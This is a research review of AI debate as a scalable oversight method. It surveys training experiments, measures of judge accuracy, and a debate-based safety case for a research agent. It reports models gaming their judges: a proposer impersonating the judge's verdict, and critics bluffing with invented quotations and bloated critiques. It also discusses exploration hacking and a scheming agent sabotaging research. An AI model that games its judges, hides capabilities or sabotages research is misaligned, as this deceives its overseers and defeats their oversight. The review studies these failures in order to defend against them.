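The transcripts show that the proposer trained without a critic learned to insert comments into its solutions in the judge's voice, as if the judge had already reached a verdict. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Proposers trained with a critic did not learn to insert these comments, though they still skipped steps and sometimes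 declared a problem flawed.

Other changes to the training did not have this effect. When the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one, the proposer learned to exploit the judge faster. Asking for short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered the peak and sped up the decline.

Kenton's team also told the proposer to give wrong answers. It did so at first, and once revealed the instruction by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But right answers earned more reward, and by the end of training it ignored the instruction and solved problems about as well as the others. This shows that training can override a prompt. A harder test would use a model that had acquired a hidden aim through earlier training, which the researchers left for later.

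### Critics that bluff

The critic's behaviour was less encouraging. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Some of its objections identified steps the proposer had skipped, while others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Its standard instructions told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but it ended up behaving just like critics told to argue against every solution, because both were trained with the same reward.

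In preliminary runs with no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, the judge found them persuasive, and the critic won on almost every problem. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

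A limit of 150 words also restrains honest critics, who may have enough room to point out an arithmetic slip but not to explain a subtle error in a long proof. Irving and colleagues wanted short statements too, but their design allowed the debate to continue for many turns.

In a commentary on the results, Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the proposer has to withstand an objection it hasn't seen. They are willing to accept a critic that lies because they keep only the proposer's first answer after training, so the critic's honesty matters only through its effect on the proposer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible, whether or not it is true. But they consider exploitation of the judge in the later turns a main unsolved problem.

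Their experiments with a weaker judge show both the danger and a partial remedy. The researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than fifty words. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed.

Letting the proposer write a rebuttal helped with the weakened judge but made no difference with the normal one. The weakened judge did worst with no critic, better with a critic, and best with both a critic and a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critic. The rebuttals were poorly argued, since the proposer answered the critic's capital letters with capitals and accusations of its own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw both sides.

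### A proposer that improves while the judge gets worse

At about the same time, a team in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, ran a similar experiment with a more troubling result. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder problems in a standard competition maths dataset, with Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, as the judge.

The proposer improved in every run. When trained with debate, it ended up with an accuracy between those of proposers trained with no critic and on the known answers, as the team had hoped. But in the longer of the two debate formats, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps of training. The critic had learned to attack every solution harshly, and the judge increasingly rejected correct answers. The critic would often agree in its opening critique that the solution looked correct, then denounce it in the last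 speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

It may seem odd that a proposer can learn from a judge that is usually wrong. The reason is that training compares several attempts at the same problem and favours those that score above the average. What matters is therefore the difference

$$P(\text{accepts}\mid\text{right})-P(\text{accepts}\mid\text{wrong}),$$

and not how often the judge accepts answers overall. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, and the proposer is right 80% of the time. The judge's verdict is then correct in only $0.8\times0.10+0.2\times0.98\approx28\%$ of cases. But a right answer still earns five times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so training continues to favour right answers.

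This works only while right and wrong answers receive different rewards. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects every answer, the rewards are all the same and the proposer has nothing to learn from. This may explain the collapse that Kenton's team saw without word limits, though they did not establish the cause.

Although the two experiments had different headline results, critics learned to bluff in both, and a weaker judge made this worse. When the MATS team used Qwen itself as the judge, the same habits appeared more slowly. DeepMind's judge was a more capable reasoning model, and the limit on critiques gave critics less opportunity to bluff. The order of speaking can't explain the difference in results by itself, because the critic also spoke last in DeepMind's main experiment.

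Kenton and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the problems is another reason. Qwen could already solve most of the MATS problems, and they think the other team limited Qwen's answers to 768 tokens to leave the model room to improve. When most answers are right, a critic gets most of its reward from making good solutions look bad. Harder problems give it more real mistakes to find. This explanation seems plausible, but neither team varied the difficulty while keeping everything else the same.

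The MATS result is also preliminary. The reported curves come from a single random seed, and the team spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the comparison without a critic. They propose penalising a critic when the proposer can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether these fixes would produce a robust game or critics would keep finding new tricks.

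Another remedy is to settle the critic's objection with an external check instead of persuasion. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a method called RLAC, which trains a critic to propose likely failures that an external check then confirms or rejects. If the critic says that an input will break a program, for example, the check could be to run the program on that input. A critic gains nothing from writing in capital letters when such a check decides the outcome, but many questions have no check of this kind.

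### Does the critic need to be trained?

Because training two debaters costs more than training one, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied in 2026 how much the critic's training contributes, using best-of-N sampling as a substitute for training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That came to more than 52,000 responses and about $500 per question. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, read the exchange and then estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

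With all the branches scored, the group could apply as much selection as it liked to either side without generating anything new. If the $N$ solutions are ranked from worst to best by the judge's score, best-of-$n$ selection picks the one with rank $r$ with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^{n}.$$

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite is chosen 18% of the time when $n=10$ and 2% of the time when $n=1$. Reversing the same formula selects the critiques that hurt a solution most.

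On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic lowered accuracy even as the judge's approval rose. Adding a critic reversed this, but selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on any of the three kinds of task (programming, grid puzzles and formal proofs in Lean). Adding a rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs. On programming and puzzles, debate also beat letting the proposer think at greater length, so the gain did not come just from using more text.

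A follow-up separated two effects of showing the judge more critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques made the scores much more reliable. Choosing the harshest critiques added little, except on programming problems when a rebuttal was included. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from combining many opinions about a solution, and less from having an opponent that argues hard against it.

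The group calls its result on critic selection inconclusive. The main experiment covered only 28 questions, and estimates get noisier as selection concentrates on a few critiques. A stronger critic may also help only once the proposer has learned to get past a weak one, and selecting from 50 solutions may not be enough to reach that point.

This could explain an apparent conflict with the DeepMind study, where preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs with no critic. Over thousands of problems, training can teach a proposer to exploit whatever a fixed critic always misses. Best-of-N selection handles each question separately, so it can't build up a strategy that works across all of them, such as impersonating the judge. It also can't find behaviour that the original model would almost never produce. Kenton and colleagues give few details about those preliminary runs, though,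 so the conflict may not be real.

On some programming problems, selection did find better critiques. In one, a walker moves at random through a tree with several arms of equal length, and the program has to calculate the average number of steps the walker takes to visit every point. Sonnet had guessed a formula from the single worked example. A weak critique tested the formula on a tree with two arms of length one and got 6 steps, the same as its own calculation, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique calculated that the right number was 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

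The correct answer is 5. The walker starts in the middle and reaches one end in a single step. Each further pair of steps takes it back through the middle to either end with equal probability, so it needs two pairs on average, and $1+2\times2=5$. The stronger critique correctly concluded that the formula was wrong, but the counterexample was wrong too. The judge reached the right verdict by accepting a confidently stated miscalculation. A critic that learns from such a success could just as easily use a confident miscalculation against a program that works.

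### Controlling how hard the debaters try

In August 2026, a new version of OpenAI's 2018 image experiment tested this kind of pressure more precisely. The researchers divided each picture into 36 cells, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only four. A consultant named what the picture showed and chose all four cells. In a debate, an opponent chose two of the four to make the judge doubt the answer.

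The players were search programs rather than trained models, so the researchers could set exactly how strongly they optimised. A player ranked its options and picked at random from the best $k$, so it played perfectly when $k=1$ and randomly when $k$ equalled the number of options. A consultant could choose from 58,905 sets of four cells, and some of these were bound to fool a judge trained only on random cells.

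As the consultant's choices improved, it named the right answer less often, because it did better by choosing the answer it could make most convincing. Between random and perfect play, its accuracy fell by 3 to 23 percentage points, depending on the set of images. With an opponent, the change in accuracy was much smaller, ranging from a 4-point drop to a 2-point gain.

Most of debate's advantage came from undoing the damage done by choosing cells to persuade the judge. A consultant that made no effort to choose persuasive cells scored less than 3 points below the best debaters on every set of images. The researchers concluded that the opponent mainly kept the other player away from the rare selections that fooled the judge.

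Debate's advantage over consultancy then disappeared when the judge could learn from the games it judged. When the judge could also see the proposed answer, consultants named 94.4% of handwritten digits correctly, and debaters with one turn each named between 93.4% and 94.1%. On a harder set of clothing pictures, the figures were 75.5% for consultancy and 75.4% to 76.2% for debate.

The judge in the DeepMind study was also fixed, so the critic may have helped there for a similar reason, by making tricks riskier rather than by explaining the mathematics. Kenton's team acknowledges it doesn't know the mechanism. But a small network that sees four patches of a picture can't follow an argument, so the image result is weak evidence about whether a judge that can reason would learn to use arguments.

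### Prover-estimator debate in small models

In prover-estimator debate, an estimator gives probabilities for the prover's subclaims. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made the first attempt to train language models under these rules. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards, and the same kind of stories as Arnesen. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided which claims were true.

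Training had almost no effect. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% in the runs with the smallest model, and its probabilities did not steadily improve. The prover's average reward remained negative or near zero, and its outputs stayed very close to those of the model it had started from, as measured by KL divergence.

Guan and Hou conclude that the problem is structural and not merely a matter of scale. They think the game may reward honesty in theory, but that the usual training methods can't find the strategies it rewards. Their description of the experiment, however, makes this conclusion hard to accept.

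The smallest models trained for up to 100 rounds, with the prover updated every fifth round, so it received at most 20 updates. A penalty also discouraged it from moving away from its starting point. The largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds, or 24 prover updates on the same schedule. A prover that hardly changes in 20 updates may need more of them. The paper's summary describes the models as having converged to degenerate strategies, but that description doesn't fit a model that has barely changed.

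The models also lacked the skills the game requires. In a sample debate, the first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the next one had little to do with the first. The estimator's guesses stayed near 50% even though it could read the story. The theory guarantees a good result only if the prover has a stable way to split the claim, so the guarantee does not cover provers whose subclaims are unrelated to the claim. Guan and Hou acknowledge most of these problems, listing small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among their limitations. They did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the rules are meant to solve.

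Arnesen's team had trained another 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate the same kind of stories, and it clearly improved. The model first learned from transcripts of earlier debates, then trained on about 7,500 pairs of speeches in each of two rounds. Its debate game was simpler, but the comparison suggests that neither the size of the model nor the stories made learning impossible.

Guan and Hou followed Brown-Cohen and colleagues' advice on how often to update the estimator, which rules out one likely cause. However, they trained the estimator to match the larger models' verdicts on every subclaim instead of using the score from the game. They sensibly propose to make the verdicts reliable, check that a model can split claims coherently, train the estimator by itself, and only then train the two together. If models still failed to learn after passing all these stages, that would be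 much better evidence of a structural problem.

### Why training can miss an honest equilibrium

Guan and Hou's broader point still holds. A theorem may show that honesty is the best strategy at equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing only its own play, but training doesn't search for equilibria. It makes a model repeat whatever scored well among the things it happened to try.

Suppose two models debate each problem eight times, as in the MATS experiment, so the critic writes eight critiques per problem. A bluff that the critic already uses 30% of the time will appear at least once in 94% of these groups of eight ($1-0.7^8$), while a careful refutation that it produces once in a thousand attempts will appear in only 0.8% of them. Even if the refutation would win more often, training can reinforce the bluff in about a hundred times as many groups, and each success makes the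 bluff more common. This is why *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats exploration as a requirement separate from the rules of the game.

Two debaters that learn at the same time can also move away from an equilibrium that they start close to. Let $b$ be how much more the proposer bluffs than it would at equilibrium, and $c$ how much more the critic checks. Bluffing costs the proposer more when the critic checks more, and checking pays better when the proposer bluffs more. In the simplest version, the critic gains $bc$ and the proposer loses the same amount. If both adjust by a small step $\eta$ in the direction that helps them, then

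$$b_{\text{new}}=b-\eta c,\qquad c_{\text{new}}=c+\eta b,$$

and therefore

$$b_{\text{new}}^2+c_{\text{new}}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(b^2+c^2).$$

The distance from the equilibrium, where $b=c=0$, grows at every step. With $\eta=0.1$ it doubles in about 140 steps, as the debaters cycle between too much bluffing and too much checking. Smaller steps slow this down, and Kenton's team reduced the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep the two roles stable. Many other influences in real training can dampen such cycles.

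To look for cycles, the team had the proposer play against critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and tested the critic against proposers in the same way. The proposer kept improving until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, after which neither clearly changed. The team saw no sign of cycling. But the critic was still bluffing after play had settled, so stability alone doesn't show that training has found the honest equilibrium.

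A flawed judge can also change the equilibrium. The theorems assume a judge that decides correctly on whatever it can check. If the judge favors arguments written in capital letters, using them is part of the best strategy, and a better training method would only find that strategy sooner. The scoring rule can also be at fault, as in the image experiment. Under one rule, each player named an answer and tried to make the judge rate it above the other player's answer. When the first player's answer was strong, the second did best by naming the same one. The score was then zero whatever cells they revealed, so neither had any reason to reveal useful ones, and a judge that saw only those cells did no better than with random cells.

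Kenton's team also tested whether the critic was capable of more than it had learned. It learned to classify fixed solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for matching the known answers, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or too inconsistent, for the critic to learn how to convince it.

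Tricks also have an advantage over honest skill because they work on almost any question. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded for right answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. For models rewarded by the judge, the gap in reward was much smaller. The researchers' explanation is that each kind of maths problem needs its own methods, whereas a sentence that fools the judge on one problem will probably fool it on the next. Even a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could therefore teach a model habits that it carries over to all the others.

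## Where do the implementations depart from the proposals, and does it matter?

In the debate proposed in 2018, two models train against each other, choose their own answers and narrow their dispute to one small claim for a person to check. Later experiments dropped some of these features, usually for practical reasons.

At least five teams have trained language models to debate before a judge. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes the earliest of these attempts, which used Claude 2. Arnesen and colleagues followed in 2024. Kenton and colleagues, Guan and Hou, and a MATS team (Wells and colleagues, *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*) followed in 2026.

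| Feature of the proposal | Who has built it | What others did instead | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters train against each other | The five teams above | Prompted ready-made models or kept their best outputs | Good: judge hacking grows during training |
| Debaters choose their answers | Kenton and colleagues in 2026, Wells and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues | Assigned one right and one wrong answer | Some: a debater with an assigned answer can't learn to pick a better one |
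| The dispute narrows to a leaf claim | OpenAI's trials with people in 2019, Guan and Hou | Had the judge assess one transcript as a whole | Almost none in either direction |
| A person judges, or a model trained on people's verdicts | Several studies with untrained debaters, Arnesen and colleagues | Used an ordinary model as judge | Good: people and models fall for different arguments |
| Nobody knows the answers beforehand | None of these experiments | Used maths, code or stories with an answer key | Unknown |
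| The debaters are far more capable than the judge | Some studies with human judges | Hid a text from the judge or used a somewhat weaker model | Mixed |

Task decomposition has moved even further from its proposal, in which people split the questions. A program split them for the 2018 puzzles, and the model splits them in the recursive agents of 2026. OpenAI's book summaries were closer to the proposal because people rated the short pieces.

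### Training and the choice of answers

Cost is one reason so many experiments only prompt their debaters instead of training them. Wells and colleagues put the price of one training run at about $250, for 100 steps with a small model and short replies. Four variants with three repeats each would cost $3,000, and a larger or newer model could cost ten times as much. Training with debate is also slower than training a proposer alone. In the DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues, only about half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, and the other half trained it to criticise. Using a separate model for each role would have doubled the memory needed.

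Experiments without training show only the direction in which training would first change a model's behavior. For example, Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no difference with prompted debaters, but they left open whether rebuttals help in training. Rebuttals did help in DeepMind's training runs with a weakened judge.

Training debaters to win may also be too vague a goal. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) analyses a game of $T$ rounds in which a responder challenges a proposer. On some sequences of questions, the responder loses every round whatever it says, so its worst-case loss is $T$ under every strategy. If it only tries to minimise that loss, never looking for mistakes is as good as any other strategy. In one example, the debate makes many errors if the players minimise their worst-case loss but few if they minimise *regret*, which is roughly how much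 worse they do than they could have done. Ordinary reinforcement learning works on average reward, so the result doesn't apply to it directly, but it shows that a reasonable-sounding goal for debaters can fail to produce good answers.

Researchers who assign each debater an answer can be sure that the debaters disagree. When Wells and colleagues let two models propose their own solutions, the models often gave essentially the same one, then either agreed or argued about trivial details. But if the researchers pick the answers, training can't improve those answers, so the experiment can't test the main purpose of the 2018 proposal. Having one model propose an answer and the other criticize it avoids both problems.

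In both the MATS and DeepMind experiments, the critic received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected the solution. The proposer could choose its answer, but the critic in effect had to argue against it, even when it was right. Irving and colleagues had wanted a game in which nobody has to lie. This departure probably explains much of the bluffing, since a critic gained nothing by honestly conceding. The obvious remedy is to allow a draw, but when Kenton and colleagues tried this in preliminary runs, the results were no better than with no critic.

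### Why Anthropic dropped the tree

Researchers at Anthropic and New York University planned their own version of debate in 2023, and Radhakrishnan explains how it differed from the original. The judge would read one continuous transcript and assess the whole argument, instead of relying on a tree of claims or a single decisive point. Debaters and judge would learn from experience which ways of arguing worked. The researchers expected this to be less brittle, but accepted that some questions would take enormous resources to settle and others might be impossible.

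That trade-off fits the priority in Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), which was to get answers people can trust, even if some questions go unanswered. A debate could end undecided if neither side made a complete and convincing case. The researchers hoped this would reduce the harm from obfuscated arguments, because the judge would not have to rule on an argument it could not follow.

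The plan was also to train the judge on questions with known answers instead of on people's verdicts. Training on known answers can correct mistakes that people share.

The experiment was simpler than the plan. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's and tried to anticipate the objections. Each question was about a story hidden from the judge and had two possible answers, and the judge always had to pick one. A debater's reward was the margin by which the judge favoured its answer.

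Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, trained on the same questions without the arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first had learned something about assessing arguments beyond memorising answers. More skilful debaters did not clearly make the first judge more accurate, so the gain seems to have come from its training. When one debater was much stronger than the other, accuracy depended heavily on whether the stronger one had the right answer.

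For questions about one short story, dropping the tree probably does little harm, since a single quotation can settle many of them. It may do much more harm in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to decide whether the final answer was right, whatever the quality of the reasoning. If the critic shows that the third line of a solution is wrong, the answer might still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem to find out. In the 2018 game, showing that a leaf claim was false would have settled the debate. The DeepMind design therefore leaves the judge with some of the work that debate was supposed to save, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.

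Restoring the tree is difficult because models must already be good at splitting claims before they can learn anything from debating the pieces, and the small models used by Guan and Hou were not. Studying deeper debates also takes a lot of computation. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* notes that its method needs exponentially more model calls as the debate gets deeper. Its experiment already needed 50,000 rebuttals per question, and twenty replies to each of those would make a million more. The number grows this quickly because the method compares every branch, whereas a debate itself follows only one. Arcadia Alignment plans to study rules that reward models for splitting a problem into simpler claims.

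### Judges, questions and gaps

Model judges are common because training needs so many verdicts. The MATS runs held 512 debates per step, or 51,200 in 100 steps. At five minutes each, one person would need more than two years of full-time work to judge them. The 2018 proposal was to use a reward model trained on human verdicts, but apart from Arnesen and colleagues, the teams mostly skipped that step. People have judged debates between other people and between prompted models, but in these studies they did not judge models trained over thousands of debates to win. Arguments that persuade models do not always persuade people, so it is hard to predict how well people would judge debates between such models.

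Wells and colleagues think AI companies may want to use their most capable model as the judge, since newer models seem no less aligned than older ones. Kenton and colleagues expect something closer to their own design, in which each generation of models judges the next. Either way, people would still need to check that the judge rules well on the smallest claims.

Researchers use questions with known answers so that they can measure success, but good questions of this kind are scarce. Elasky and colleagues abandoned several benchmarks because too many of the answers marked as correct were wrong, and others because their models already solved almost every problem. The remaining questions are mostly hard mathematics and programming problems, which are unlike the research reports that motivated the proposals. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell persuasion from sound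 reasoning when a question has no definite answer, and no experiment has shown otherwise.

The results on the size of the gap between debaters and judge are mixed. Elasky and colleagues measured how many problems each model could solve alone:

| Debater / judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Did debate beat consultancy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | Yes |
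| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | No |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | No |

The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair have almost the same gap in problem-solving ability but opposite results, so that ability is a poor predictor of whether a judge can use a debate.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of models on questions about common misconceptions. The judge did better as its general ability rose, but the debaters' ability made no visible difference to their results. Across four kinds of oversight game, including debate, the overseer succeeded less often as the system it oversaw grew stronger relative to it. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but the experiment assumed that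 the debaters would really argue against each other, which two copies of a dishonest model might not do.

### Is judge accuracy the wrong measure?

Most of these studies score a method by how often the judge is right. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that this is a mistake if the aim is to train honest models. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the answer a model picks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer to more than 90% of a sample of school maths problems, so the judge would be just as accurate without having overseen anything.

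They propose measuring how much a model gains by telling the truth. The researchers run the method twice on the same question, with the model arguing for the right answer in one run and for a wrong answer in the other. If $p_\top$ is the probability the judge gives to the right answer when the model argues for it, and $p_\bot$ is the probability it gives to the wrong answer when the model argues for that, the *agent score difference* is

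$$\text{ASD}=\log p_\top-\log p_\bot.$$

If a judge gives a truthful model's answer a probability of 0.8 and a lying model's answer 0.6, the difference in log probability is $\log 0.8-\log 0.6\approx 0.29$. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero, so a lying model does as well as an honest one.

A harsh judge who accepts 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, as in the earlier example about the MATS experiment, produces a difference of $\log 5\approx 1.6$. In their experiment, however, Sudhir and colleagues used a version based on Brier scores, which simplifies to $2(p_\top-p_\bot)$. Under that version, the harsh judge scores 0.16 and the judge who gives 0.8 and 0.6 scores 0.40, so the order reverses. Anyone who uses the measure to choose a training method therefore needs a formula that matches how the training turns verdicts into rewards.

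The experiment covered 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some of the stronger models had a calculator, but the judge did not. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 out of a maximum of 2, compared with 1.24 for the judge alone and 1.23 for a judge who read one side's argument. Consultancy, in which the judge could also ask questions, scored between 0.28 and 0.37. So the conversation made this judge much easier to mislead, and debate was only slightly better than no help. The number of turns made no significant difference, but Sudhir and colleagues point out that in theory extra turns help only on much harder problems.

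Sudhir and colleagues' measure, like judge accuracy, is an average that can hide rare but dangerous failures, so they suggest looking at the worst cases as well. The measure also relies on models that lie when told to, and a model with its own reasons for lying might lie better.

### Critics without a debate

Much of the related work keeps the critic and drops the rest of the debate. Saunders and colleagues studied model-written critiques of summaries in 2022, and McAleese and colleagues studied model-written critiques of code in 2024. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary of these studies, the critiques helped people find flaws, but the critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote better critiques, while their own work became harder to criticise. Both studies are too old to show what current models can do, but the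 training experiments of 2026 showed that critics still invent problems.

In 2025, Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek addressed this problem while training models to write mathematical proofs. A verifier looks for errors in a proof and scores it, and a further check assesses whether the errors it reports are real. The verifier's reward depends on both the accuracy of its score and the result of this check, so it can't earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for an invented reason. Wells and colleagues suggest a similar penalty for spurious objections in debate.

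A single critique takes fewer resources than a debate and provided most of the measured benefit in the study by Elasky and colleagues, but the critics in that study had no incentive to mislead. When the critic and the author are copies of a model that tends to promote bad answers, the 2018 proposal relies on the reward for winning to make them oppose each other. A critic that earns nothing for winning lacks that incentive to oppose the author, so its usefulness depends on how it was trained.

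### What would a safety case need?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Buhl and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), works out what such an argument would require for an AI agent that does research for the company that built it. The agent spends about 12 hours in an offline data centre doing what would take a person one or two weeks, then sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. The sketch excludes questions that depend on value judgements.

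The argument assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly often enough, and that the model standing in for them during training does too. UK AISI is mainly concerned about mistakes that people share. Researchers can measure these in mathematics, but the results may not carry over to other subjects, where they can only look for biases they already know about. It is also unclear how low the error rate has to be. The experiments with human judges test part of this assumption, on stories and short factual claims, but none tests the judgements that AI research would require.

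A dishonest debater must also be unable to win with an obfuscated argument. UK AISI's sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to prevent this, but that protocol works only for stable arguments, and the sketch gives no evidence that the relevant arguments are stable. Prover-estimator debate also has no cross-examination, so a judge who sees only leaf claims might not notice if a debater shifted the meaning of a word between subclaims. Guan and Hou trained models under these rules but did not test them on obfuscated arguments, so this premise rests on theory.

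The next premise is that the models have explored enough strategies in training. They might miss a good one by chance or avoid it deliberately, which is called *exploration hacking*. For example, training can't reinforce a counterargument that the model never uses. UK AISI acknowledges that nobody knows how to rule this out. One idea is to hold the proposer fixed and train the critic further. If the proposer's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the proposer had not been holding back. Kenton and colleagues' matches between earlier and later versions of their players are a weaker check, because they can't reveal a strategy that no version tried.

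Good behaviour in training may not continue in use, either because the tasks change or because the agent was pretending. The sketch therefore requires developers to keep training the agent while it is in use, based on debates that assess its actions and finished papers. None of the five teams tried this. In the most relevant result, from DeepMind, accuracy held up over many training steps with a critic but fell without one. If continued training taught the agent to exploit its judge, the agent would become less safe over time.

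Finally, the setting must be *low-stakes*, meaning that a few mistakes can do only a little damage. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and an average of ten (0.1%) are bad. This is tolerable if sabotaging the research takes a hundred bad actions, but not if it takes five. UK AISI assumes every error is as harmful as possible, as if the agent were a highly competent schemer. To make sabotage harder, a checker trained by debate would examine each paper several times and reject it if any debate went against the paper.

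The error rate must also hold within each run, because an average of 0.1% over a thousand runs would allow one run in which every action was bad. Separate runs must not coordinate, or small errors could add up. Debate experiments can't establish any of this, because it depends on the security of the data centre and on how much harm a false paper could do. If a few errors could be catastrophic, continued training would come too late, and UK AISI has only early ideas for such cases.

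UK AISI says that current techniques do not support a strong argument of this kind. Elasky and colleagues say their work tests one prerequisite: whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal on tasks with checkable answers.

### Forecasts that do not break down

Even if every premise held, some good answers might have no argument that a debate could use, because some truths may be knowable only through rules of thumb learned from many examples. UK AISI lists this possibility among the ways its case could fail.

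In forecasting, there may be no leaf claim for a judge to check. For example, an experienced forecaster says there is a 30% chance that a government will fall this year, and cites its small majority and an unpopular budget. An opponent who says 15% can accept both points and still disagree about how much weight they deserve. That disagreement may be hard to break down into checkable claims because each forecaster learned how to weigh such facts from hundreds of earlier cases.

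The forecaster could argue from its track record instead. Suppose that 60 of its 200 similar forecasts at about 30% came true. The judge can check a sample of them, and a few mistakes in the count won't matter. This argument is stable, but it shows that the forecaster is reliable without showing why this forecast is right. It also requires many similar cases with known outcomes. Few or no such cases exist for predicting whether a new safety method will still work on a much more capable model, and a large part of an AI research agent's predictions would be of this kind.

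A well-designed debate would leave these questions unanswered. That is safe, but a company could get a direct forecast from the same model, and the forecast might well be accurate. UK AISI notes that if models struggle to turn what they know into explicit arguments, they may also take far longer to learn to debate honestly during training, even on questions where a good argument exists.

### Immature engineering or a flawed idea?

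Michael argued in 2024 that the modest results reflected a lack of investment. He said models were poor at debating and judging, and he expected debate to need the kind of effort that companies had put into RLHF. Some later evidence supports him. The three pairings in which debate helped in May 2026 included the strongest models tested, and DeepMind benefited from training once it limited the length of critiques. Some failures have mundane causes. Arcadia Alignment turned off its debaters' hidden reasoning to save money. As a result, critics often raised several false objections before finding a real one, and by then the judge no longer trusted them.

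But better engineering can also make the debaters better at deceiving the judge, which DeepMind's critic models did before the word limit was introduced. Obfuscated arguments are a deeper problem because they arise even when both debaters are skilled and the judge makes no mistakes. More computing power might help a critic find the flaw in such an argument, but a more capable proposer can make the argument longer.

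The engineering explanation looks better for training and chosen answers, since researchers restored both in 2026 and got some of the best results so far. There is much less reason to be confident in it for long arguments. Anthropic dropped the tree partly because it seemed brittle, which is a doubt about the design as well as the resources it needed. No team has yet trained capable models to split claims and then tested whether they can hide a flaw from each other. If honest debaters still lost after such training, on questions that have stable arguments, the idea or its theory would be at fault.

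Michael also doubts that a working debate would solve alignment. A judge can reward true statements by a common standard, but people want different things, often fail to say what they want, and are sometimes wrong about it. Someone could regret a plan even after a debater had shown that it would do exactly what they asked for.
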